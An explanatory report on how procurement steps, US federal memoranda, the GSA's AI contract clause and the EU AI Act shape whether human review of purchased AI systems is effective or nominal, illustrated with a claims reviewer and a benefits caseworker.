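# How procurement requirements shape the design of human oversight of AI in enterprises

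## How a purchase decides who reviews an AI system's outputs

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is any arrangement by which people watch, question, correct or stop an AI system. The most familiar form is human review, in which a person examines an output, such as a recommendation to refuse a loan, before or after it takes effect. Some laws require human review for decisions with serious consequences, and many organisations promise it in their policies. How the review works in practice depends largely on how the organisation bought the system.

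Most organisations that use AI did not build it. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities and found that five of the cities had no capacity to develop their own AI. In 2023, US senator Gary Peters said that over half of federal agencies' AI tools were bought. Procurement, the process of acquiring goods and services from outside, therefore determines much of what a reviewer can later see and do. The buyer, which acquires the system and usually runs it, specifies its requirements. The vendor, which sells the system, responds, signs the contract and delivers. By the time the reviewer starts work, other people have designed the screen and set the workload.

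### Where the reviewer sits

An insurer might buy a system that reads each claim and recommends paying or denying it, and employ a reviewer to check the recommendations. The insurer can require her to approve each output, so that no letter goes out until she has accepted or changed the recommendation. It can let the system settle claims by itself while she monitors it and intervenes when something looks wrong. Or it can have her review a sample of settled claims, or only those that policyholders appeal.

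Having a reviewer approve each output gives her the most chances to catch an error but takes the most labour. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisor, recommends this for most high-risk uses in a non-binding guide to human oversight, even where volumes are high, though it concedes that volume rules it out in many other settings. Monitoring needs fewer people but depends on their attention, which fades when errors are rare. Review after the fact takes even less labour. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor points out that sampled decisions have taken effect before anyone reviews them, and that people outside the sample may suffer errors nobody notices. If an insurer samples 10 per cent of claims at random, about nine in ten wrongful denials never reach the reviewer unless the claimant appeals.

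Buyers take some risk when they copy engineers' and regulators' shorthand for these arrangements into their documents. "Human-in-the-loop" usually means that a person approves each output. The meaning of "human-on-the-loop" is less settled. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) uses it for supervisors who intervene only when necessary, whereas AESIA uses it for review after a fully automated action. If a buyer asks only for a "human on the loop", a vendor could provide either live monitoring or a monthly review of the records. A buyer who wants a particular arrangement has to describe it in ordinary words.

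### Nominal and effective oversight

Oversight in any of the three arrangements can be nominal or effective. Nominal oversight satisfies the written requirement but rarely changes a wrong output. Effective oversight detects and corrects a known, acceptable share of wrong outputs. The EDPS similarly distinguishes involvement that improves decisions from a "symbolic gesture". For every tender, questionnaire, audit and contract, the question is which requirements a buyer and a vendor could meet with nominal oversight alone.

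The most readily available statistic, how often reviewers agree with the system, does not show whether they are catching its errors unless it is also known how many outputs were wrong. The EDPS cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in which police officers followed the recommendation in 95 per cent of cases. Suppose the insurer's reviewer has the same rate. If the system is wrong on five claims in a hundred and she overturns exactly those five, she has caught every error. If it is wrong on fifteen and she overturns only five of them, her agreement rate is still 95 per cent, but ten wrong decisions go out.

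*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used analysis of what a reviewer needs to be effective. It takes the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argues that a person achieves this if and only if she meets four conditions.

- Causal power: she can make a difference to the system or its effects. The claims reviewer has it if her rejection stops the denial letter. She has only what Sterz and colleagues call a "pseudo-option" if the letter goes out regardless, or if a manager must countersign every override (a decision to change or reject an output) and never does. The EDPS describes a real case of this kind in Poland, where advisers could formally change an algorithm's classification of job seekers but some local managers discouraged or forbade it.
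- Epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation to see that something is wrong and what would put it right. A screen that shows "deny" and a confidence score does not give her that. She needs the policy, the claimant's documents and the grounds for the recommendation, along with some idea of where the system tends to fail.
- Self-control: she can choose a course of action and carry it through, which includes being able to keep her attention on the work. At 240 claims in an eight-hour shift she has two minutes for each. Exhaustion wears this condition down, and so does automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking.
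- Fitting intentions: she wants to catch errors. If the insurer pays her a bonus for claims closed, each careful check costs her money. The EDPS finds this condition missing in Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering welfare overpayments, where performance targets rewarded staff for the number of debt notices they issued rather than for getting them right.

Sterz and colleagues adopt an account on which the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility. An insurer that names a reviewer but gives her no time or no power has therefore not made her responsible for the errors she passes, whatever her job description says, though it has made her likely to be blamed for them.

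The analysis is conceptual and has limits as a purchasing tool. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and deliberately leave open how much is enough in a given setting, so a buyer still has to decide what share of wrong denials the reviewer must catch. When the EDPS restates the conditions, it replaces self-control with "agency", which it explains as the ability to override the system when appropriate. The EDPS covers time and attention elsewhere, but a buyer who copied only its short list into a tender would ask for authority twice and omit a manageable workload.

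### What the vendor controls and what the buyer controls

Some of these conditions depend on the vendor, who controls the screen, the explanations and what the system logs. Others depend on the buyer, who decides how many reviewers there are, who they are, how they are trained and whether they may reject an output. AESIA's guide divides responsibilities in nearly the same way. The vendor should supply the interface and the technical means to intervene, and the buyer should choose the level of autonomy, adapt the governance rules to its own organisation and run the acceptance tests.

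For systems it classes as high-risk, the European Union's AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the vendor and the buyer. *Article 14* requires oversight measures that the vendor builds into the product, measures that the vendor identifies for the buyer to carry out, or both. *Article 26* requires the buyer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It leaves the buyer free to organise its own resources for the task and sets no minimum number of reviewers or time per case.

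Sterz and colleagues sort the factors that help or hinder oversight into technical design, the individual and the environment, and mark which condition each one affects. None of their five examples of technical design, which include intervention options and understandable outputs, contributes to self-control or fitting intentions. Their examples for those two conditions (training, motivation, exhaustion, job design and conflicting roles) all concern the person or the workplace. If that mapping is roughly right, a requirement addressed only to the vendor leaves half of the conditions untouched. The mapping is illustrative, though, and the boundary between technical and other factors is less sharp than it suggests. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), a study based on workshops, argues that interface designers can make fitting intentions more likely by making the work motivating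 and satisfying. Some useful measures also need action from both the vendor and the buyer. For the claims reviewer to form her own view before she sees the recommendation, the vendor must build a screen that holds it back, and the insurer must allow her the extra time.

The vendor can truthfully say that its product supports human review because it has an override button, and the insurer can truthfully say that it has assigned a trained reviewer, even if she passes claims at two minutes each without the documents she would need to question them. The insurer cannot discover this on its own if the logs do not record what the system recommended, what she decided and how long she took. AESIA asks for the system to record the proposed action alongside the final one, but the vendor has to build that feature and the buyer has to be able to read the records. Employees in three of the cities told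 Johnson and colleagues that some vendors had refused to hand over data collected on city staff or residents.

### The purchase, step by step

Public purchases above a certain value tend to follow a fixed order of steps. Johnson and colleagues found that the cities they studied used much the same order for buying AI as for buying school buses, though they skipped steps in many AI purchases. The sample leans towards large US cities. Private companies have more freedom over the order but use many of the same documents.

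A purchase begins when a department describes a need, such as a backlog of claims. At this point the buyer alone sets the requirements, and it can decide which decisions the system will affect, which of the three arrangements applies and how many hours of review it will pay for. The Office of Management and Budget's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a White House memorandum, directs US federal agencies to bring together staff from fields such as acquisition, IT, privacy and law. They must judge early whether the system is likely to have "high-impact" uses, in which the AI's output is a main basis for decisions with serious effects on people, infrastructure or strategic assets. The memorandum also encourages agencies to test candidate products in conditions close to real use. A buyer that includes its own reviewers in those tests learns something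 about epistemic access while it can still decide not to buy.

The buyer states its requirements and invites bids in a document called the solicitation. Procurement staff usually assemble it, with technical requirements from the IT department and a description of the work from the department that will use the system. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Buying AI* (2026), a short handout for government buyers, advises them to "insist on human oversight". That is sound general advice, but if it is copied into a solicitation, every bidder can agree to it. The insurer would do better to require that the screen show the claimant's documents beside the recommendation, that an override take effect before the letter goes out, and that the logs record both decisions with their times. It could also require the vendor to help measure how many planted errors its reviewers catch.

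Vendors then answer a standard questionnaire, written by the buyer or an outside body, about the product and its controls. Because vendors write the answers themselves, this is the step where a buyer can most easily accept a description of oversight in place of actual oversight.

In one city that Johnson and colleagues studied, a panel of ten employees scored each vendor from 1 to 15 on criteria such as the project plan and the team's qualifications, then met to choose three finalists for a live demonstration. Human review influences the result only if it has its own criterion with enough weight to change the ranking. According to the Open Contracting Partnership's *Your role as a procurement officer*, technology and project teams set criteria with advice from procurement, but procurement officers can have the most power over the evaluation model. The people who understand a claims reviewer's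 daily work may therefore have little say in how many points the reviewer's tools are worth.

Lawyers on both sides write the contract, generally from templates. How much the buyer can change depends on what it is buying. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* guide suggests that buyers of an off-the-shelf product compare the vendor's standard licence terms with their own requirements and look for gaps, while buyers of a customised system can write their requirements in. A contract can set terms for access to logs, how the override function behaves, training, notice of updates and the vendor's part in later tests. But the cities had to sign before they could use systems that vendors kept behind a paywall, and they often did not renegotiate afterwards. Once harms appeared, several employees regretted the terms they had agreed to. One city had trouble reaching its vendor and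 then found that the contract allowed it five support calls.

Before the system goes live, the buyer can run an acceptance test to check that it meets the requirements. These tests commonly cover the software, and AESIA would have them cover the reviewers too. Its guide describes a "forced error" mode, built by the vendor, that makes the system produce some wrong outputs so the buyer can see whether staff notice. In the guide's example, an insulin pump proposes an unsuitable dose, and the doctor has to spot it, mark it as wrong and enter the right one. This is the earliest point at which anyone can measure effective oversight directly, but only if the buyer requested the mode in the solicitation. A good result on the test day is weaker evidence of how reviewers will perform in the sixth month, after they have seen thousands of correct recommendations in a row.

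Once the system is in operation, the buyer's managers write the documents that matter for oversight, such as task descriptions, shift plans and targets. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, includes a maximum workload per shift, an explicit right to override in the task description and authority to halt the whole system without reprisal. It also has managers track error detection and override frequency, and plant anomalies at regular intervals where this harms nobody. AESIA would confine forced errors to test environments, so an insurer that wants to plant them in live work needs a safe way to remove them, and probably the vendor's help. The checklist also states that a system that needs frequent human intervention to function correctly should not be in production, which is a warning to buyers who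 hope that review will make up for a poor product.

It is often unclear who should measure how well a purchased AI system performs. Seven of the employees Johnson and colleagues interviewed thought the vendor should be responsible for monitoring and audits. One department bought a gunshot detection system but received no performance evaluations or guidance on how to assess it, so it had to create its own metrics.

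At renewal, the buyer can revise the terms based on its experience of the system. For US federal agencies, the memorandum's rules apply to options to renew or extend a contract as well as to new solicitations, from 180 days after its issue in April 2025. The insurer could ask for a better screen, or cut the daily quota if its records show that the reviewer misses more errors late in the shift, but it will have those records only if the original contract provided them. Vendors also add AI features to products already under contract, as several cities discovered, so a renewal may be the first time anyone asks who reviews the outputs of those features.

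## United States federal rules and the General Services Administration's AI clause

For US federal agencies, the duty to provide human oversight comes from M-25-21, a memorandum on the use of AI. The Office of Management and Budget issued it in April 2025 with a companion, M-25-22, the acquisition memorandum described above. Under M-25-21, an agency that runs high-impact AI must ensure "human oversight, intervention, and accountability suitable for high-impact use cases". It must also train the people who operate the system to interpret its output and, where practicable, provide a fail-safe that reduces the risk of significant harm. Other minimum practices include testing before deployment, an impact assessment, continued monitoring and a way for affected people to appeal. An agency's chief AI officer may waive a practice for a particular use.

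If a federal agency, rather than an insurer, bought the claims system, it would decide for itself whether "suitable" oversight meant forty reviewers with twenty minutes for each claim or four reviewers with two minutes. M-25-21 requires the agency to monitor the AI but doesn't set the share of wrong outputs that reviewers have to catch, so the agency can comply in good faith and still have only nominal oversight.

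Whether a system is high-impact depends on whether its output is a main basis for the decision, so appointing a reviewer does not by itself take the system out of that category. A denial that an officer signs after two minutes still rests mainly on the system's recommendation. An agency might argue that its officers weigh the evidence independently and that the output is only one factor among several. If the agency has kept records of override rates and review times, they would help show whether that is true.

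M-25-22 applies the high-impact category to procurement through the early judgement described above. The memorandum also encourages agencies to use performance-based terms, which state the result a vendor must achieve and leave the method open. Such terms could cover human review, for example by requiring that trained officers using the vendor's screen catch nine in ten planted errors. M-25-22 does not require agencies to choose such a measure, and an agency could just as easily define performance by speed or uptime. The memorandum does not apply to national security systems, to AI that a contractor uses incidentally, or to AI features in common commercial products.

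An executive order of July 2025 also limited agencies to buying AI models that follow "unbiased AI principles", as the reporter Will (2026) explains in *‘Hallelujah’*. The order covers what a model produces and adds no requirements for the person who checks that output.

All these rules bind agencies, so a vendor has to build or hand over something only if its contract with an agency requires it. The General Services Administration (GSA) has drafted standard contract wording for such requirements.

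### The March 2026 draft

GSA manages contracts through which other agencies buy, including the Multiple Award Schedule, under which vendors sell commercial products on pre-negotiated terms. It updates the Schedule's terms for all vendors through periodic "refreshes", so a standard clause can apply to many purchases that no AI specialist reviews. GSA published the first draft of its AI clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, on 6 March 2026 in connection with Refresh 31 (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*).

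Most of that draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), deals with ownership of data, security and the origin of the AI. Human oversight has one paragraph, (e)(3). Under it, the contractor must give the government a way to carry out "human oversight, intervention, and traceability". Where the system reasons in steps, retrieves documents or acts as an agent, it must also summarise the steps between input and output. The summary must be accessible through the output, an audit trail and, "as applicable", the user interface. At a minimum it has to cover:

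- the intermediate actions the system took and its decision points;
- model routing, meaning which of several models handled a request, with the rationale;
- how the system retrieved information, with full attribution, direct links and relevant excerpts from the sources it used.

These records could help the claims reviewer a lot. Suppose the system recommends denying a claim because it arrived after the deadline. A summary in the form the draft describes would link to the deadline in the policy and to the claimant's form, and include the excerpt the system read as the date. The reviewer could open the form and see that the system had misread 1 March as 7 March. Without the link, she would have to search the file for a reason to doubt the recommendation, and with two minutes per claim she probably would not. The paragraph improves what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access.

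This paragraph of the clause does much less for the overseer's causal power. Its opening words include "intervention", but every item on its minimum list is a record, not a control for stopping an action, holding back a letter or replacing a recommendation. A vendor could supply all three kinds of record, add a button that flags an output for later attention and plausibly claim to have provided a means of intervention. The wording is close to that of M-25-21, except that "traceability" replaces "accountability". The change makes sense in a document addressed to vendors, since a vendor can deliver a log but cannot decide which official answers for a wrongful denial. As a result, the contract covers the part of the duty that software can perform and leaves the rest with the agency.

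Other provisions of the draft affect human review indirectly. On request, the contractor must provide existing documentation of the system's known limitations, its performance metrics and anything else the agency needs for the impact assessment under M-25-21. An agency could use this information to tell reviewers where the system tends to fail. The contractor must also set up a channel through which the government can report operational concerns without classifying them as incidents. The channel matters because the draft's duty to report incidents within 72 hours uses a definition from federal information security law that would cover a stolen file but ordinarily not a series of wrongly denied claims.

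The draft's last paragraph lets an agency and a vendor supplement or revise paragraph (d), on data and licences, and paragraphs (f) to (h), on privacy, portability and model changes, when they agree a particular order. It omits paragraph (e), which covers human oversight. This prevents a vendor from negotiating the oversight requirements away, but the draft also does not provide for an agency to strengthen them. An agency that wanted an override to take effect before a letter goes out would have had to put that in its own description of the work.

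### From the June draft to the clause in force

GSA extended the comment period on the first draft to 3 April, then rewrote the draft. The second draft appeared in the Federal Register on 17 June 2026, in GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), with comments due by 3 August. Its new title referred to safeguarding data within large language models (LLMs), AI models that generate text in response to prompts. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) described an exception for products in which the LLM is incidental to the main purpose of the purchase, and wrote that contractors "should expect that line to be tested". The draft also had four flow-down clauses, one for each role in the supply chain, containing terms that the main contractor must impose on its own suppliers.

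GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer and issued the final wording at the end of September. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, explains that GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, an agency-wide departure from its acquisition regulation that stands until GSA withdraws it or replaces it through formal rulemaking. Contracting officers could use the clause at once and may add it to existing contracts at their discretion. It took effect on 19 October 2026. GSA planned to add it to the Multiple Award Schedule on 6 November as part of Refresh 34, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an October 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. The wording may change again, because formal rulemaking will include another round of public comment.

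Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, describes the final wording from the viewpoint of a private buyer who might copy it. Paragraph (f) of the final wording replaces the March draft's record requirements in paragraph (e)(3) with weaker ones. The table compares the provisions that matter most for review.

| Subject | March 2026 draft | Clause in force since 19 October 2026 |
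|---|---|---|
| Products covered | AI capabilities of any kind | Products in which an LLM is a material feature and handles government data |
| Records of processing | Intermediate actions, routing and retrieval sources, as a minimum | Intermediate actions, routing, retrieval sources and human-reviewer access, to the extent that the system performs and records them |
| Where the records appear | Output, audit trail and, as applicable, the user interface | A documented application programming interface (API), including an administrative audit trail |
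| If the capability is missing | No allowance | Best-effort development and an interim means |
| Tools for the government's own tests | Contractor must provide them | Contractor must make best efforts to provide them |
| Suspension by the government | Until the vendor resolves performance issues | At any time |

The narrower scope excludes some of the systems for which review matters most, because the clause applies when a purchase involves an LLM and government data, regardless of how serious the decision is. A statistical model that scores claims without generating text can be high-impact under M-25-21 and still fall outside the clause. VioGén and the Polish system for classifying job seekers both sorted people into categories without an LLM. A federal agency that bought a similar system today would have to provide oversight but write its own terms for the records, while an agency buying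 a chatbot to help staff draft memos would get the clause automatically.

The limit "to the extent that the system performs and records" is sensible for a product that does no retrieval and so has no sources to list, but it also lets a vendor disclose less by logging less. The allowance for missing capabilities partly counters this, because the contractor is still expected to try to build what the clause requires and to offer something in the meantime. However, a vendor can make its best efforts and still not finish before the contract ends. Zava recommends that a buyer pull one summary during the pilot and check what is missing, which would reveal the gap while the buyer can still refuse to sign.

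Administrators and auditors are more likely than claims reviewers to see records delivered through an API, a channel through which one program gets data from another. An administrator or auditor can use the API to export thousands of records after the event, but a reviewer cannot use it unless the agency or the vendor builds a screen that displays the result beside the claim. If nobody pays for that screen, the agency can own a complete record of what the system did while the reviewer sees only the word "deny" and a score.

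"Human-reviewer access" is the item on the list that most directly concerns the reviewer. It could mean a log of who opened a record, or a way for reviewers to reach the records. A log would help measure how often reviewers look at the evidence before they approve. Access to the records would also be useful, but neither would give reviewers authority to change an outcome.

According to Zava, the clause also states that the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". The warning is useful because a fluent account of why a claim fails the deadline test may persuade a reviewer even if the deadline had little to do with the output. A link to the claimant's form is safer evidence than the summary, since the reviewer can check the date herself. Agencies should repeat the warning in their training and on reviewers' screens.

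### What the clause leaves to the agency

The March draft refers to reviewers only by implication, as the people through whom the government would "implement" oversight. It does not specify who they are, how many claims each may handle in a day, whether their rejection of an output is final, or what share of errors they must catch. Zava reports no such term in the final paragraph (f) either. Two of the conditions Sterz and colleagues identify, self-control and fitting intentions, therefore depend entirely on how the agency organises the work.

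It is reasonable for the clause not to limit reviewers' workload. GSA writes one clause for thousands of purchases, and a limit that suits disability claims would make no sense for a tool that summarises meetings. A vendor also cannot set an agency's staffing. But M-25-21, which does bind the agency, requires only that oversight be suitable. An agency that includes the clause in its contract and files an impact assessment can comply with both documents even if nobody has decided how long a reviewer gets for each case.

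The evidence that vendors must supply also cannot show whether human review catches errors. Under the final clause, as Wiley Rein's alert summarises it, a contractor demonstrates compliance through flow-down terms, subcontractor attestations and documented due diligence. It must also report a material violation within 72 hours and provide guidance where compliance depends on how the agency configures the product. These are reasonable ways to check data protection, which is the clause's main purpose, but a vendor can assemble all this evidence of compliance before anyone has reviewed an output.

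Paragraph (j) of the final clause lets an agency run automated benchmarks on the system as its own users have it configured. A claims agency could use these tests to estimate the system's error rate, which it needs to interpret how often reviewers agree with the system. If it tested 1,000 old claims with known correct outcomes and the system got 60 wrong, the estimated error rate would be 6 per cent. If reviewers overturned 2 per cent of the system's recommendations, they would be missing at least two thirds of the errors, assuming that live claims resemble the old ones.

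The benchmark by itself tests only the AI system. To test the human reviewers, the agency would have to place some of those 60 wrong recommendations in their ordinary queue. The clause gives the agency the means to find the errors but does not require it to test reviewers with them. Zava, who is more interested in product quality than in review, makes the related point that a buyer gets little from the right to test unless it has its own set of test cases.

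Changes to the model can make what reviewers have learned less useful. After six months, the claims reviewer may know that the system misreads handwritten dates and check those first. If the vendor replaces the model, the new one might read dates well but misapply an exclusion in the policy, and she would spend her two minutes checking the wrong thing. The final clause, like the March draft, requires reasonable efforts to give the government access to a successor model alongside the old one for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 days for a minor one. An agency could use that time to have reviewers work through old cases with the new model and learn what errors it tends to make.

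That window is less secure when the contractor does not control the model. If an outside developer retires it, Zava explains, the contractor need only pass on the notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide the successor as soon as it is available. The length of the warning then depends on the developer's own notice period. Zava cites a case in which Anthropic gave 61 days' notice that it would retire a model on 30 November 2026. The contractor must also report changes that degrade accuracy or weaken safeguards, but the seven-day deadline starts only when it identifies the change. Reviewers in the claims office may therefore approve a worse system's output for weeks before the notice reaches them.

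The strongest power of intervention in the final wording is the government's right, as a customer, to suspend the system at any time. The agency could use it to switch off a claims system that had begun to deny valid claims in large numbers. The right does not help a reviewer who thinks one denial is wrong, and she probably could not invoke it herself. For her reports to trigger a suspension, the agency would need an internal rule that sends them to an official with that authority.

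### Industry objections and problems for integrators

*Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies with serious complaints about the clause, including about the possible exclusion of open-source AI and the unbiased AI principles. Two of the clause's requirements directly affect human oversight and are hard to meet for companies that build on somebody else's model.

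Some contractors may be unable to obtain records of a model's intermediate steps. Many companies that sell AI to agencies are integrators, which build a product around a model that another company developed and runs. An integrator may have no right to make the developer disclose what happens inside the model, and one with a few government contracts has little leverage over a developer with millions of customers. This would have been a serious problem under the March draft, which made the contractor responsible for its service provider's compliance with the whole clause. An integrator could have been in breach for not providing information it had no way to get.

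An integrator can produce some of the records without the developer's help, because its own software usually controls which documents to retrieve, which model to call and what to do with the answer. It cannot log processing that stays inside the developer's service. The integrator's records are probably more useful to the claims reviewer, since they include the policy and the claimant's form. The final wording roughly follows this division by limiting the duty to functions that the system performs and records.

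GSA also changed which suppliers the terms cover. The June draft based a supplier's obligations on its role, but in the final clause the requirements flow down only to subcontractors that handle government data. Will reports that Nvidia had argued for this approach in its comments, writing that obligations should follow "the data, not the model's authorship". If an integrator sends claims to a developer's hosted model, the developer handles government data and the terms should flow down to it. If the integrator runs a downloadable model on its own servers, the developer never sees the claims, but the integrator controls the system and can keep more of the records itself. The main contractor remains responsible for compliance and must use best efforts to vet its AI subcontractors. A developer may still refuse, and the reviewer would then lack whatever the developer withheld.

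The March draft also required "eyes off" handling, which barred the vendor's staff from looking at the government's prompts and outputs except where strictly necessary to provide the system or respond to an incident. The vendor had to log and justify any access and keep it to a minimum. The rule did not restrict the agency's own reviewers. But an integrator could have struggled to guarantee this handling for a model run by another company if that company's policies let its staff review content.

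A rule that bars vendors from reading real outputs also hurts quality, because vendors often find faults by reading a sample of them. The agency's reviewers are then almost the only people who can notice a pattern. Suppose the system misreads one clinic's forms. Each reviewer might see two such claims a month and miss the pattern, while an engineer reading 500 outputs together could find the cause in an afternoon. The March draft made this worse by also barring the use of feedback that contained government data to improve the system, except in performing the same contract.

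The argument for the restriction is also strong. Claims files contain medical and financial details that claimants gave to the government, not to a software company. A vendor with free access could also learn about the government's operations or use the material to train products for other customers. The draft left room for both interests, because its data-handling rules applied "unless otherwise expressly stated by the ordering agency". An agency could have authorised a vendor to read a logged sample, with names removed, solely to find errors.

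The final clause allows access to companies that provide hosting, technical support, security, maintenance and similar services, but "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract. It is debatable whether a regular quality review counts as necessary. An agency that wants its vendor to look for errors should say so in the order, because a cautious vendor will otherwise not give its staff access. Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law at George Washington University, told Will that the government is still working out how to protect its information without undermining the product's performance. She thought the final definition of protected usage information had made the line clearer.

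### The Defense Department, Anthropic and limits set by vendors

In the purchases described so far, the buyer wants human oversight and the vendor has to support it. The Defense Department and the AI developer Anthropic took the opposite positions in a dispute in early 2026. The department gave Anthropic an ultimatum to allow use of its model for "all lawful purposes", according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*. Anthropic wanted to keep contractual limits on some uses, including autonomous weapons. All federal agencies were then ordered to stop using the company's technology.

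A vendor that forbids the use of its model to select and attack targets without a person's decision is making human oversight a condition of sale. The government has serious reasons to resist such a condition. Elected officials and the law, rather than a supplier, should determine what the armed forces may do, and a commander needs to know that a company will not withdraw a tool during an operation because it disagrees with how the tool is used. A supplier's restrictions can also change when its management changes.

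In the vendor's favor, the developer may know more than the buyer about how often its model fails and in what conditions. "Lawful" is also a lower standard than "reliable enough to use without a person checking", particularly where legislation has not caught up with what the technology can do. And a company that expects its product to make dangerous errors in a particular use bears some responsibility for them if it sells the product for that use, even if the buyer accepts the risk. But a contractual limit can require a person to approve each attack without ensuring that she has the time and information to refuse, so a buyer can comply in name only, as with any other review requirement.

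The March draft of the GSA clause would have settled the matter in the buyer's favour for civilian purchases as well. It gave the government a licence to use the AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing to produce outputs or conduct analyses because of the contractor's or service provider's "discretionary policies". The draft specified that this did not require anyone to retrain the model or alter its weights, the numerical values that determine its behaviour. A vendor might therefore have had to remove a filter it had placed around the model, but not refusals it had trained into the model itself.

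Some developers' policies forbid customers to automate decisions about matters such as credit, employment or benefits without human review. Under the March draft, the clause would have overridden any conflicting commercial terms, so an agency that wanted to deny claims automatically could have argued that the developer's condition no longer applied. M-25-21 would still have required suitable oversight for a high-impact system, but the agency would have decided what was suitable, and the developer could not have insisted on more.

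GSA withdrew the broad licence in the June draft, as the law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The final clause still takes precedence over contractors' conflicting policies and terms of service. Without a right to every lawful use in the clause, it is harder to argue that a developer's demand for human review conflicts with it. An agency and a vendor who disagree about that demand would do better to settle it before signing, by naming the decisions the system may not make alone and the officials who must make them.

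## The European Union's AI Act and model contract clauses

Under the US federal rules, a vendor owes an agency only the oversight features that their contract requires. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places duties on vendors directly, so some of those features are legally required even if the buyer doesn't ask for them. Under the Act, the "provider" is the organisation that develops a system, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name. The "deployer" is the organisation that uses the system. In most purchases, the vendor is the provider and the buyer is the deployer.

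The Act's human oversight duties cover only "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as filtering job applications, scoring credit and deciding who is eligible for public benefits. AI can also be high-risk if it serves as a safety component of a product covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as a lift or a medical device.

The insurer's claims system may fall outside both lists. The only insurance uses in Annex III are risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, and deciding a claim is arguably neither. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, cites insurance claims routing as a use that needs a careful, written decision on whether it is high-risk. Annex III would plainly cover the same software if a public agency bought it to decide benefit claims, so the examples below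 follow a caseworker at a benefits agency.

A buyer can also become a provider under Article 25 if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. An agency that buys a chatbot to summarise letters and later has it recommend benefit decisions would itself have to design the human oversight. The original vendor would have to help unless it had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. A buyer that might want such a use later should check for that exclusion before signing.

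### When the duties apply

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and a year later for Annex I products. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it came into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 to Annex I products, according to the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. Only one had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service keeps up to date.

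The legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Omnibus's changes are mostly cosmetic and only give the EU more time. Raposo objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, but the description also fits human oversight reasonably well, because the Omnibus moved the dates without changing the wording of Articles 14 and 26.

The dates affect purchases that buyers are making now, because Article 111 has a special rule for existing systems. If a high-risk system is on the market or in service before the duties start, they apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A benefits agency that installs a system in mid-2027 could therefore run it for three years before Article 14 or Article 26 applies. A private lender could run a credit-scoring system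 indefinitely without these duties if its design doesn't change significantly. During that time, either buyer gets the Act's oversight requirements only if it writes them into the contract, although data protection law has its own rules on automated decisions.

### The five abilities in Article 14

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can "effectively" oversee it. It lists five things overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The provider must also write instructions for use, which go to the buyer, and technical documentation that assesses what oversight the system needs. The technical documentation is meant for regulators and certification bodies, so a buyer who wants to read it should ask for it in the contract.

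Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to monitor it for anomalies. The instructions already have to state the expected accuracy and the known circumstances that affect it. But the caseworker could not tell from a single figure of 94 per cent which files to distrust. The agency could ask for error rates by type of case, such as handwritten forms or self-employed applicants, and some real failures from the vendor's tests. It could then give the instructions to a few caseworkers and test whether they can identify the files that need the closest check.

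They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. This is the weakest item on the list, since a person can know about the bias and still give in to it. A vendor could claim to meet it with a warning on the login screen. Training slides are poor evidence too, because they show only that somebody told the caseworkers about the problem. The agency would learn more from the results of a forced-error trial. If the vendor has never run one, the agency could ask for the mode that AESIA describes and run the trial itself.

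The agency can more easily test whether people interpret the output correctly. Suppose the screen shows "ineligible, 80". That might mean 80 in 100 such applicants were ineligible in the past, or that this applicant ranks above 80 per cent of the others, or only that the model produced an internal score of 0.8. The agency can show the screen to caseworkers who have never used the product and ask them what the number means. If half of them get it wrong, a longer manual probably won't help, and the vendor should change the screen.

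The agency should ask for a demonstration, in its own workflow, that staff can disregard, override or reverse an output. A caseworker rejects a recommendation in a test case, and the agency checks whether the refusal letter stops, whether the payment system receives the new decision and whether the overnight update restores the old one. Because "reverse" suggests outputs that have already taken effect, the demonstration should include restoring a benefit that the system stopped last week. The agency should also time how long it takes to accept and to reject a recommendation, since a caseworker with a long queue has a reason to accept if accepting takes one click and rejecting takes a form with six mandatory fields.

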